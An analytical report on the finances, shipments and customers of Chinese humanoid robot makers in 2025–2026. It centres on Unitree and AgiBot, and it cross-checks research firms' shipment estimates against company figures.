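Unitree's operations brought in 194 million yuan of cash in the first nine months, 54.69% less than a year earlier. The company said it had spent more on materials, wages, research and selling. Its operating cash flow was still positive, so the business covered its running costs without using the money from its flotation. Cash flow is harder to distort for long than profit, which depends on judgements about when to record sales and costs. However, it is a poor measure of how well the robots sell, because a company uses up cash both when it stocks up for a busy season and when it is left with unsold goods.

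Most of the missing cash went into inventory, which rose 177%, from 368 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.019 billion at the end of September. Suppliers financed much of this increase by waiting for payment, as the amount Unitree owed them rose from 245 million to 693 million yuan. Inventory therefore grew by about 203 million yuan more than the amount owed to suppliers, which is close to the 193 million yuan gap between net profit and operating cash flow.

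Gasgoo takes the inventory as a sign that Unitree is stockpiling components for upcoming orders. That is possible, and buying memory chips before prices rise would also make sense. In Unitree's last published breakdown, for the end of 2025, parts and half-finished robots made up three-quarters of the stock, and finished goods in its warehouses made up only a tenth. But the September total isn't broken down, so it could equally include thousands of finished robots without buyers.

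Unitree's inventory has grown faster than its sales. In September it had enough for about nine months of sales at the third quarter's rate, up from five or six months at the end of 2025. A large inventory is a risk when prices are falling, because a company has to write down goods it can no longer sell for more than they cost. Writing off a tenth of the September inventory would cost about 102 million yuan, nearly all of the third quarter's profit.

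### Investment or weaker economics?

Unitree's results have two possible explanations. The company may have chosen to earn less now to build AI that would make its robots more useful later. Or it may be earning less on each sale as competitors catch up, while its research spending draws attention away from that.

The first reading explains why profit fell at all. Before research costs, Unitree's profit rose by about 15% over the nine months and by about 25% in the third quarter. Unitree had room to spend more on research. It spent 8.53% of its revenue on research in 2025, against an average of 24.70% at the four Chinese robot makers its prospectus uses for comparison. Its share rose to 14.47% in the first nine months of 2026, still well below that average. Its high profit in 2025 came partly from spending so little. Z Finance argues that costs of this kind will bring in revenue later if robots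 that can do more kinds of work lead to repeat orders.

The second reading explains why profit before research rose so much less than revenue. Each extra yuan of revenue in 2026 brought in about 0.44 yuan of gross profit, compared with an average of 0.60 the year before. Selling expenses rose by 0.24 yuan for each extra yuan of revenue, compared with an earlier average of less than 0.07. Research spending affects neither figure. It also can't explain why gross profit fell by about 61 million yuan between the second and third quarters, which accounts for roughly half of the drop in earnings over that period.

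Unitree may also have had little choice about its research spending. The company conceded in its prospectus that it had concentrated on the robots' bodies and movement, had put relatively little into the AI that understands tasks, and had not yet collected real-world training data on a large scale. Competitors including AgiBot had already started collecting data at that scale. If Unitree has to keep spending at this rate just to keep up with them, the research is closer to a running cost than an investment, and profit will not recover when a project ends.

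On these figures, investment is the likelier reason for the fall in profit, but the lower margin is more worrying. Unitree can cut research if it disappoints, and with 7.35 billion yuan in the bank it can afford years of spending at the current rate. It has less control over prices. Gross margin fell by about four percentage points in each of the last two quarters, and at the third quarter's revenue, a four-point fall reduces gross profit by about 26 million yuan. If margin kept falling at that rate while revenue and spending stayed the same, Unitree's profit before tax would reach zero in a little over four quarters.

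## How have other Chinese robot makers fared?

Other Chinese makers are growing too, but few make a profit. UBTech, a humanoid maker listed in Hong Kong, doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026 but still lost 339 million yuan. Leju, a smaller maker that has applied to list in Shenzhen, grew quickly in 2025 but did not make a profit. At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025.

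The table covers the same six months for the four largest companies. The figures for Siasun and Unitree are their nine-month totals minus the third quarter. Rokae mainly makes robot arms.

| Company | Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Profit or loss (million yuan) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | January–June 2026 | close to 2,000 | not given | not given | spoken |
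| Siasun | January–June 2026 | 1,451 | −13% | −189 | unaudited |
| UBTech | January–June 2026 | 1,269 | +104% | −339 | unaudited |
| Unitree | January–June 2026 | 1,152 | +49% | +274 | unaudited |
| Rokae | 2025 | 522 | +61% | −179 | audited |
| Leju | 2025 | 258 | rose sharply | not yet profitable | audited |

Unitree is the only one of the six with a published profit. 投资者网's *订单火热却赚不到钱？* (2026), a review of third-quarter reports across the robot supply chain, similarly found that most makers of complete robots increased their revenue but not their profit, while the companies that sell them motors, gears and joints did better.

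### Siasun

Siasun's third-quarter revenue was about 428 million yuan higher than a year earlier, but its first-half revenue had been about 209 million yuan lower. Part of the third-quarter jump is due to the timing of large projects, since a few early sign-offs can move a lot of revenue between quarters.

Siasun's sales of industrial robots more than doubled in the first half, but its revenue fell by 52% for automated assembly and testing systems and by 61% for warehouse systems, the China Business Journal reported. The company will probably record more project revenue later, since customers' advance payments had risen 34% to 2.29 billion yuan by the end of September.

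Siasun's loss for the first nine months grew by about 159 million yuan. Its third-quarter report shows four changes that together exceed that amount. Research spending rose by 87 million yuan, losses on investments (mainly stakes in other companies) grew by 60 million, provisions for bad debts worsened by 39 million, and finance costs rose by 29 million, mostly because of exchange-rate losses.

Only the research spending has a clear link to humanoids, and it also pays for chip-making equipment and for software that coordinates groups of robots. Siasun plans to test its humanoids first in factories, where it already has customers. Its third-quarter report lists no revenue from them. Siasun is therefore best treated as a company preparing to enter the humanoid business, and its sales as evidence of demand for factory automation.

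### UBTech

UBTech's products include classroom robots, driverless delivery vehicles, lawnmowers and cat litter boxes as well as humanoids. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was 1,269 million yuan and gross margin was 44.7%, up from 35.0% a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Full-size humanoids and related services brought in 590 million yuan, up from 38 million a year earlier. The company sold 921 of these robots, up from about 45. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026) links the higher margin to the change in what UBTech sells.

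Humanoids accounted for 85% of the increase in UBTech's revenue. Another 139 million yuan came from garden machinery, car parts and hydraulic components, a line that had no sales a year earlier. Without that line, revenue grew by 82%. Companies rarely build a business of that size within a year, so UBTech's growth probably includes an acquisition, much as AgiBot's total may include Swancor. Sales of everything except humanoids and the new line fell by about 7%.

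UBTech's results for the first half of 2026 look weaker against the previous six months. Werner reports in *UBTech Robotics grows sharply in 2025 as humanoid business scales up* that the company had revenue of 2,001 million yuan in 2025, including 821 million from 1,079 full-size humanoids. Subtracting the first half leaves about 1,380 million yuan and 1,034 humanoids for the second half. In the first half of 2026, total revenue was 8% lower than that, and UBTech sold 11% fewer humanoids, which brought in 25% less revenue.

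Some of that drop may be seasonal, since UBTech earned more than two-thirds of its 2025 revenue in the second half. However, average revenue per humanoid also fell, from about 757,000 yuan to 641,000. That is still nearly four times what Unitree earned per humanoid in 2025, partly because UBTech's figure covers only full-size robots and includes services. UBTech aims to produce 10,000 humanoids a year, but it sold less than a tenth of that number in the first half.

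UBTech's loss narrowed by 23%, but the year-earlier loss included 72 million yuan of share-based pay. Without that cost, the loss narrowed by only 8%, even though gross profit rose by 350 million yuan. One reason it didn't narrow more is that UBTech took a 91 million yuan charge, equal to about 7% of revenue, for customer debts it doubted it would collect. The same charge was 1 million yuan a year earlier.

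### Leju and the makers of industrial robots

Graduates of the Harbin Institute of Technology founded Leju in 2016, a few months before Unitree began. They started with small and medium-sized humanoids because full-size ones were expensive and hard to build, according to 鲁's *宇树对手，要IPO了* (2026). Leju had revenue of 258 million yuan in 2025, about 15% of Unitree's, and had not yet made a profit, according to 中金在线's *机器人上市提速 乐聚仍待盈利拐点* (2026).

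Leju has been cutting prices to sell more robots, which TMTPost's *降价冲销量，乐聚智能IPO的一步险棋* (2026) calls a risky move for a company seeking a listing. The plan can work if larger volumes lower the cost of each robot faster than the price falls. But its competitor Unitree still had a gross margin of about 50% in the third quarter and could cut its own prices in response.

Leju's accounts will get a closer check than AgiBot's figures. It applied in May to list on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growing companies, and the Securities Association of China then selected it for an on-site inspection.

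Makers of industrial robots have had mixed results. Dobot, best known for robot arms that work beside people, increased its revenue by 106.6% to 316 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Its gross margin stayed at about 47%, whereas Unitree's fell.

Rokae is more directly connected to humanoids. Nearly half of China's ten leading embodied AI companies use its arms or are switching to them, according to 数智研究社's *小米押注的机器人公司要上市了* (2026). But for three straight years, Rokae's operations have used more cash than they brought in. Its customers take more than 220 days to pay, and it had only 14.8 million yuan in cash at the end of 2025.

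Youibot makes mobile robots that move materials and inspect industrial plants. It had revenue of 340 million yuan in 2025 and has not made a profit in nine years, according to *在《流浪地球2》里打工的机器人，要去港交所敲钟* (张, 2026). Growth rates at small robot makers can depend on a few contracts. Youibot's revenue from battery makers, for example, rose more than fivefold in 2025, when several large projects finished together, and then fell by 38% in the first half of 2026.

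### The companies that failed

The count of 29 failures covers robotics as a whole and comes from Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026), which used two databases of Chinese companies. The table shows the failures with the most detailed press accounts, including OneStar, a start-up backed by the carmaker Geely. A contributed article in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *泡沫破裂？首批人形機械人獨角獸掀破產潮* (2026), describes OneStar's closure.

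| Company | What it made | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infore Robotics | arms on wheeled bases, factory automation | in liquidation since July 2026 | few sales, failed projects |
| Dataa Robotics | robots that run on cloud computing | in liquidation | no lasting market, then no cash |
| DeepBlue Robotics (Shanghai) | whatever kind of robot was in fashion | in liquidation since May 2026 | parent company spread itself too thin |
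| Smorobot | pool-cleaning robots | facing a bankruptcy petition since September 2026 | customers paid late |
| Wujing Dynamics | embodied AI | stopped work eight months after its founding | staff could not reach the controlling owner |
| OneStar Robotics | embodied AI | disbanded within six months | no workable product or business plan |

The best-documented case is Infore, which Infore Group set up in March 2020. The group is owned by the son of the founder of the appliance maker Midea. Infore's investors included ByteDance and Meituan, two of China's largest internet companies, and it reached a valuation of $500 million within ten months.

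In 2021, Infore won a contract worth nearly 90 million yuan to automate a light-bulb workshop for Foshan Lighting. Its engineers spent long periods in the factory trying to make their equipment work with several other suppliers' equipment. Two years after the deadline, Foshan Lighting had not accepted the system, according to *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026). Infore sued for 104 million yuan, and Foshan Lighting countersued. The court ordered Infore to return 26.9 million yuan and remove the equipment at its own expense. Infore is known to have won only one other public tender, worth 845,000 yuan, for a hospital robot.

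By 2025, Infore had revenue of 4.33 million yuan and a loss of 67 million. It owes nearly 5 million yuan in wages to at least 63 former employees. Li Lun, an investor and director, has accused its managers of extravagance, including after-tax salaries of more than 3 million yuan and an office that cost 28 million yuan to decorate. No audited document supports those claims, according to 易's *一批濒临死亡机器人公司的最后挣扎* (2026). Whether or not they are true, a company with so few sales would eventually have run out of money.

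Dataa failed on a larger scale. According to the HK01 article, it raised more than 5 billion yuan and reached a peak valuation of 22.3 billion yuan, yet courts were trying to collect only 35.3 million yuan from it when a creditor sought its bankruptcy. A valuation is based on what investors last paid for a stake, so it isn't cash a company can use to pay wages. The article argues that such companies treated fundraising as their main business before they had real revenue.

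Smorobot failed for a different reason. People bought its pool cleaners, but it had to pay for parts and wages before customers paid for the robots. UBTech and Rokae also have trouble collecting payment, but UBTech can raise more money from shareholders, and Rokae sought a stock market listing to do the same.

Few of the companies in the table are known for humanoids, so dividing the 29 failures by China's 140 humanoid makers would not give a failure rate. Other counts use different definitions. 易 found nearly 50 robot makers worldwide that had closed or run into serious trouble in five years, about 67% of them in the last two years. The number may have risen partly because there are more robot companies, and recent failures are easier to find than old ones.

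### The makers without published results

Companies that publish results are usually among the strongest, because they have grown large enough to list their shares or their founders have good news to announce. Companies that fail stop reporting. The average growth of companies that still report therefore overstates how the whole industry has done, an error known as survivorship bias. The Global Times article covered only three companies in an industry of more than 140 humanoid makers.

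Shipments give a rough idea of how much business other makers have. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43.1% of the world total, which implies a total of about 22,500. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped more than 16,700, leaving at most 5,800 for all other makers combined. Even if no foreign company shipped any, the other Chinese makers would average about 42 robots each over the six months, and UBTech alone sold 921.

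Most of these makers must rely on investors to cover their costs, and funding is as concentrated as sales. According to a count in 潮涌AI's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026), 226 embodied AI companies disclosed new funding in the first half of 2026. The top 20 raised about 33 billion yuan. The rest shared about 12.4 billion yuan, an average of roughly 60 million each, which is less than Infore lost in 2025.

More humanoid makers are likely to fail, because many are still young. Infore, Dataa and Smorobot date from earlier funding booms, around 2017 and 2021, and Infore lasted six years before its liquidation. Start-ups that raised money in 2025 and 2026 may not have spent it yet. Wang Han, a partner at the investment firm Laurel Ventures, told Yicai that another group of robot companies could close, and that the survivors would be those that keep improving their products, win new orders and control their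 costs.

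## How many humanoid robots are sold, and why do the counts differ?

Estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100 to nearly 25,000 robots. AgiBot ranks first in all three counts below, but its market share varies from 35% to 44%.

The research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG) gives the lowest count, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives the middle count. IDC gives the highest, according to Gasgoo.

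| January–June 2026 | World total | Change on a year earlier | AgiBot | AgiBot's share | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | about 19,100 | +272% | about 8,400 | 44% | about 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | about 22,500 | nearly +300% | about 9,700 | 43.1% | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | +432% | over 8,600 | about 35% | fewer than AgiBot |

Forbes' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Up 300%* pointed out that SAG and Counterpoint rank the same five makers in the same order: AgiBot, Unitree, Galbot, UBTech and Leju. By Counterpoint's count, Galbot shipped over 1,100 robots, UBTech about 1,000 and Leju 650. That leaves only about 3,000 for all other makers in the world combined.

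The firms disagree much more about the rest of the industry than about AgiBot. Their counts of AgiBot's robots differ by about 15%, but IDC counts nearly 16,000 robots from all other makers, about 50% more than SAG's 10,700. IDC therefore gives AgiBot a much smaller share than SAG does, even though it counts slightly more AgiBot robots.

A broader definition of "humanoid" can't fully explain IDC's higher total, because the growth rates imply that IDC counted about 4,600 robots in the first half of 2025, fewer than SAG (5,100) or Counterpoint (about 5,600). IDC may include a type of robot that hardly existed in early 2025, such as very cheap small humanoids.

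### The counts for 2025

Estimates for all of 2025 differ even more. Omdia counted about 13,000 robots worldwide, including 5,168 from AgiBot, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). IDC counted about 18,000, including about 5,200 from AgiBot, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Counterpoint counted about 16,000.

*Embodied AI*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese production at 12,800 humanoids, about 90% of the world total. This looks low, because Unitree built more than 6,500 that year and AgiBot at least 4,000. That would leave no more than about 2,300 for all the other Chinese makers, including UBTech, which sold 1,079 of its full-size model alone.

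Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* describes Counterpoint's 16,000 as installations, whereas Omdia counted shipments. This difference can't explain why Counterpoint's figure is 3,000 higher, because robots are shipped before they are installed, so installations should be lower than shipments. Counterpoint also seems to treat installations and shipments as the same thing. It expects shipments to rise by 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, which implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025.

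Omdia and IDC agree almost exactly on AgiBot, so their 5,000-robot gap comes from other companies. Omdia's estimate for Unitree was about 1,300 robots below the company's own figure. The rest of the gap probably comes from smaller makers and cheaper robots, judging by IDC's revenue estimate of $440 million, or about 3.1 billion yuan. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech account for roughly 2.7 billion yuan of that, which leaves some 6,200 other robots at about 60,000 yuan each, while Unitree's humanoids averaged almost three times as much.

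### What counts as a humanoid

There is no standard definition of a humanoid robot. IDC's *The Rise of Humanoid Robots* describes the market data as fragmented and without a common benchmark, though IDC has an interest in saying so because it sells its own classification as the remedy. IDC says its China team tracks about 90% of world shipments by maker, so the remaining 10% or so has to be estimated another way.

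Counterpoint, SAG and IDC all count wheeled robots with a humanlike upper body. They also count half-size robots, and IDC has a separate full-size class for robots at least 1.5 metres tall, according to Zhang in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%*.

The makers prefer narrower definitions. Unitree (2026) counts only what it calls "pure" humanoids, excluding its two-armed wheeled robots, and advises against adding different types together. UBTech's full-size category covers robots more than 1.6 metres tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

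As a result, three companies can each claim first place for 2025. AgiBot leads if wheeled robots count, at least in Omdia's and IDC's figures. Unitree leads among robots with two legs, and *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, ranked it first in the world. UBTech ranks itself first in full-size humanoids with 1,079 sold, but IDC puts AgiBot first in IDC's own full-size class with 1,300. The difference in height limits may not matter much, since AgiBot's current full-size model is 1.74 metres tall. UBTech's exclusion of remote-controlled robots is harder to check, because many humanoids can work with or without an operator.

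Small robots could soon affect the totals more than wheeled ones do. PrimeBOT, which makes "personal robots" for consumers, built its 10,000th on 8 November, two weeks after its 5,000th, according to *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026). AgiBot takes about three months to build 5,000 robots. Counterpoint and SAG expect 50,000 to 60,000 shipments in 2026, so including or excluding 10,000 consumer robots would change their totals by at least a sixth.

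### AgiBot or Unitree?

AgiBot's lead over Unitree depends largely on its wheeled robots. These made up 1,412 of its first 5,000 robots, or 28%, according to AGIBOT (2025). The table estimates how many of AgiBot's robots had legs by applying that share to later and annual counts.

| Period and count | AgiBot | Unitree | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Omdia | 5,168 | about 4,200 | AgiBot |
| 2025, Omdia for AgiBot, Unitree's own figure | 5,168 | over 5,500 | Unitree |
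| 2025, the same without wheeled robots | about 3,700 | over 5,500 | Unitree |
| January–June 2026, Counterpoint | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | AgiBot |
| The same without wheeled robots | about 7,000 | over 7,000 | about level |
| January–June 2026, SAG | about 8,400 | about 5,900 | AgiBot |
| The same without wheeled robots | about 6,000 | about 5,900 | about level |

The 2025 result does not depend much on the 28% estimate. By 8 December, AgiBot had built 3,588 robots with legs since its founding, fewer than Omdia's low estimate of Unitree's shipments for the year.

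The estimate matters more for 2026. Counterpoint says AgiBot's full-size, half-size and wheeled series are developing "in a balanced manner". If wheeled robots made up a third of AgiBot's shipments, Unitree would be slightly ahead in both counts, but AgiBot would be ahead if it sold mostly half-size performing robots. On this evidence, neither company has a clear lead in two-legged robots.

Excluding AgiBot's wheeled robots is not obviously fairer. A factory that needs a robot to test tablets on a flat floor has little use for legs, and the wheeled models are among the more expensive ones. The two companies sell partly different products, which a single ranking doesn't show.

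### Estimates and company figures

Research firms have to estimate sales that companies keep private, and the errors can be large. In early January 2026, Omdia published an estimate that Unitree had shipped 4,200 humanoid robots in 2025. On 22 January, Unitree disclosed its shipments for the first time and put them at more than 5,500 (Shen, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*), so Omdia's estimate was at least 24% too low. Omdia's estimate for UBTech, about 1,000 according to CGTN (2026), was only 7% below the figure in the company's results.

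Even Unitree's own figures differ. The company sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to the prospectus figures in Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). It sold 5,215 of them in 2025, about 300 fewer than it says it shipped that year. The most likely reason is timing, since a company may deliver a robot in December and record the sale only after the customer accepts it. Unitree's recorded sales for 2025 exceed Omdia's count for AgiBot by only 47 robots.

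AgiBot has given two figures for its own first-half shipments. The 8,600 it gave in September matches IDC's count, and the 9,700 it gave in October matches Counterpoint's. The difference of about 1,100 is larger than UBTech's sales of full-size humanoids in the same six months.

It is also unclear how many robots AgiBot shipped in the first half of 2025. Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* reports SAG's growth rate of 562%, which implies about 1,270 shipments in that period, while AgiBot's claim of tenfold growth implies about 860.

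### How fast AgiBot builds robots

AgiBot's production dates are more precise than any of the shipment counts. The company finished its 10,000th robot on 28 March 2026 and announced it two days later, according to OFweek's *AGIBOT Rolls Out Its 10,000th Humanoid Robot* (2026). It delivered the 20,000th to the theme-park operator Chimelong on 24 September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026).

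| Robot | Date | Time since the previous milestone | Robots per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | January 2025 | | |
| 5,000th | 8 December 2025 | about 11 months | about 12 |
| 10,000th | 28 March 2026 | 110 days | 45 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 | 92 days | 54 |
| 20,000th | by 24 September 2026 | 88 days at most | at least 57 |

AgiBot's production rate nearly quadrupled in the winter of 2025–26, then rose by about 20% in the spring and perhaps another 5% in the summer. The summer increase was larger if the 20,000th robot was built some weeks before its handover. AGIBOT (2026) said in June that it had "further extended this acceleration", but its dates show fairly steady output of about 5,000 robots a quarter during 2026.

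A shortage of factory capacity is probably not the reason. AgiBot can make more than 100,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026), but it is building them at about a fifth of that rate. This fits Peng's remark in October that the constraint was what customers would pay.

AgiBot's breakdown of its first 5,000 robots included no four-legged or cleaning robots. If AgiBot still counts the same way, its 20,000 robots are all humanoids in the broad sense that includes robots on wheels.

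### Robots built and robots shipped

Press reports often confuse production with deliveries. AgiBot announced in June that it had produced its 15,000th robot, but *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) described it as the 15,000th delivered. A more serious case is Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half*, which credits Unitree with delivering 18,000 two-legged humanoids in the first seven months of 2026. That would be close to SAG's worldwide count for the first six months.

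Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reported in August that Unitree had built around 18,000 humanoid robots in total. It had built roughly 7,000 by the end of 2025, so it built about 11,000 between January and 12 August. If it built them at an even pace, it made about 8,900 in the first half of the year, which is 1,900 to 3,000 more than the research firms think it shipped. The gap is smaller if production sped up over the summer. Some of the extra robots may be in the large inventory that Unitree reported in September.

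The shipment counts for AgiBot are a problem because they account for nearly every robot it has built. The company had built about 15,100 by the end of June 2026. Omdia counted 5,168 shipped in 2025 and Counterpoint counted 9,700 in the first half of 2026, a total of 14,868. That leaves only about 230 robots to cover everything AgiBot shipped before 2025, its unsold stock and the machines it uses itself.

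That is hard to believe of a company that runs its own sites for collecting training data. Either at least one count is too high, or "shipped" includes robots that AgiBot sent to its own subsidiaries. SAG's lower count for the first half of 2026 would leave about 1,500 robots, which is more plausible, and would raise AgiBot's average revenue per robot by about 15%.

### Makers outside China

Chinese companies shipped far more humanoids in 2025 than American rivals such as Tesla and Figure, according to the Omdia data that Ngo reported. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts the Chinese share at 95% of just over 18,000 robots. That leaves about 900 for all other makers combined, a number AgiBot now builds in less than three weeks.

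Chinese makers still accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to SAG, which means all other makers combined shipped fewer than 600 robots. Tesla had yet to start full-scale production of its humanoid, Optimus, in January, and Unitree's prospectus in May described the third-generation Optimus as starting small-batch trial production.

Shipment counts may understate Tesla's activity because robots that a company uses in its own factories aren't shipped to customers. Unitree's prospectus treats Tesla's factories as one of its advantages and warns of direct competition once Optimus reaches commercial production.

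China is also by far the largest market, with Chinese customers buying more than 85% of the robots, SAG estimates. Chinese makers would have supplied about four-fifths of the humanoids sold outside China even if foreign makers had sold none of theirs in China. The Chinese makers' position could weaken in the United States, where, TechRepublic reports, new rules generally prevent new foreign-made models of advanced robots from being approved for sale. Models already approved can stay on the market.

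IDC's figures are harder to interpret because its count for China could mean robots sold there or robots made by Chinese companies. IDC attributes 77.9% of first-half shipments, or just over 19,000 robots, to China, and gives AgiBot more than 45% of the Chinese market. If the 19,000 robots were sold in China, AgiBot's share would be about 8,600, which is its worldwide total. It would then have sold almost nothing abroad, although AGIBOT (2026) said in March that a "substantial number" of its first 10,000 robots were going to other countries. If the 19,000 were instead made by Chinese companies, foreign makers would have shipped more than 5,000, about nine times the maximum possible under SAG's count.

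## Who buys the robots, and for what?

Most humanoid robots still go to customers who use them for performances, research or recording training data. Factories and warehouses received about 18% of the robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

| Use, January–June 2026 | Share of shipments | Robots, out of about 22,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance, plus research, education and data collection | over 60% | about 14,000 |
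| Service and guidance | about 19% | about 4,300 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

The first row combines two categories. Counterpoint calls one of them "data production & research" in its English release, but the Chinese name given by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* also covers education. The combined share fell slightly from a year earlier, while the shares for manufacturing and logistics rose.

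IDC's figures for 2025 look similar. Entertainment accounted for 36.8% of shipments and education and research for 24.6%, according to a brokerage report, 浦银国际's *AI 从数字网络走进物理世界* (2026). IDC (2026) reports that performances, education, data collection and guided tours together made up more than 85% of deployments. That leaves fewer than 2,700 robots for factories, warehouses and all other uses in 2025, compared with Counterpoint's figure of about 4,000 for factories and warehouses alone in six months of 2026. Industrial use seems to be growing, although the comparison mixes two firms' methods.

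Unitree depends more on research customers than the industry as a whole. According to the prospectus it filed in March, research and education customers accounted for 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, commercial customers for 17.39% and industrial customers for 9.01%. Counterpoint found that Unitree kept its advantage in research and education in the first half of 2026, but gave no percentage.

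That 73.6% share of revenue is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of robots. The same share of the 5,500 humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025 would be about 4,000 robots, or nine-tenths of IDC's worldwide total for research and education. Universities and laboratories may buy more expensive versions, which would make their share of revenue larger than their share of robots. IDC may also classify some of these customers differently.

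Other makers sell to different customers. UBTech's customers are mainly car and electronics manufacturers, Counterpoint says, while Leju has placed robots in several data-collection centres. AgiBot's half-size X2 is common in China's rental market for robot performers. Galbot works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies.

### How many went to data-collection centres?

In August 2026, The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reported that up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in the first half of the year, or around 13,000 machines, may have gone to data-collection centres. It noted that estimates vary.

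The research firm SAG, by contrast, estimates that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of first-half shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. TechRepublic reported the estimate and wrote that factories had "finally put bipedal bots to work".

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | robots deployed worldwide | over 85% in performance, education, data collection and guided tours |
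| Unitree | January–September 2025 | its own humanoid revenue | 73.6% from research and education |
| Counterpoint | January–June 2026 | robots shipped worldwide | over 60% in entertainment, research, education and data collection |
| SAG | January–June 2026 | robots shipped worldwide | over 70% in industrial and commercial uses |
| The Economist | January–June 2026 | humanoids made in China | up to 70% to data-collection centres |

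The Economist's figure of 13,000 robots going to data-collection centres does not fit Counterpoint's breakdown. Service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 37%, which leaves at most 63% for the two largest categories. Entertainment must have at least 19%, because service ranks third with that share. Research, education and data collection can therefore have at most about 44%, or 9,900 robots. That is about 3,000 too few, even if all of them went to data-collection centres.

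The real number would be lower still, because the category also includes universities and schools. If half of the 7,000 humanoids Unitree shipped went to them, at most about 6,400 robots would be left for the centres.

The Economist's figure and SAG's can both be right only if many robots were counted in both categories. If 70% of robots went to data-collection centres and 70% to industrial and commercial uses, at least 40% must have been counted in both. At the centre in Wuhan that The Economist visited, robots practise in a mock café, pharmacy, convenience store and factory line, and a research firm could record a robot there under the job it is practising. Counterpoint also describes automated pharmacies as important places for gathering training data, so a robot that fetches medicine in a real shop may belong in both categories too.

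"Commercial" is a vague category too. In Counterpoint's data, service, manufacturing and logistics robots make up only 37% of shipments. To reach 70%, SAG must count as commercial many robots that Counterpoint puts in other categories, most likely those that businesses hire to perform at events. SAG's figure is therefore poor evidence that most humanoids work in factories.

The number of centres gives another check. Interact Analysis, a consulting firm cited by The Economist, counts 53 centres in China and another 34 planned or under construction. If the 53 received 13,000 robots in six months, they averaged about 245 each. The Wuhan centre, which the magazine calls "sprawling", has up to 100. A centre under construction in Shanghai will have room for 1,000, so a few very large sites could raise the average. Unfinished centres may also have ordered early, but even spread over all 87, the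 robots would come to about 150 each.

IDC's 2025 ranking also suggests a lower number. It lists data collection separately, in third place behind research and education, CGTN reported. Data collection therefore accounted for less than 24.6% of the 18,000 robots, or at most 4,400 for the year. Reaching 13,000 in the next six months would require about six times as many robots per month.

On this evidence, data-collection centres probably took several thousand robots in the first half of 2026, and 13,000 looks too high. Even so, the centres are one of the largest groups of customers. Their orders could fall sharply if the public money that funds most of the centres ran out, or if developers found a cheaper way to train robots.

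### Theme parks and shops

The largest single site on record for AgiBot's robots is Chimelong's Spaceship theme park in Hengqin, near Macau. Chimelong reopened the park on 24 September 2026 with more than 300 of the robots at over 100 points, according to 深圳新闻网's *超300台具身智能机器人，在横琴“入职”！* (2026). Some dance, perform a trapeze act or play table tennis with visitors. Others give directions, greet hotel guests, teach children about the sea, pour tea, make coffee or fill popcorn tubs.

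黄 (2026), in a short Xinhua report, *国内规模化AI机器人主题乐园亮相横琴*, counts nearly 1,000 robots at Chimelong Spaceship. Blooloop's *China's Chimelong Spaceship integrates more than 300 robots across park* (2026) gives a figure of more than 300, as does Gasgoo. The lower figure is safer, since AgiBot has no reason to understate its biggest showcase, but Xinhua's reporter may have included robots from other makers.

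It is unclear whether Chimelong bought the robots, because the press accounts give no price and do not say who owns them. AgiBot formally delivered its 20,000th robot to the company at the reopening, which suggests a sale, but People's Daily Online's *The world's first large-scale embodied AI theme park opens in Zhuhai* (2026) describes the park as "jointly developed" by the two companies, which have also set up a joint research institute. Chimelong's chairman, Su Zhigang, called the park's crowds a valuable commercial testing ground for Chinese robots. AgiBot may have sold the machines at full price, leased them, or supplied them cheaply in return for publicity and data.

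AgiBot builds 300 robots in less than a week. At its average revenue per robot, 300 would bring in about 62 million yuan, or 3% of its reported first-half revenue.

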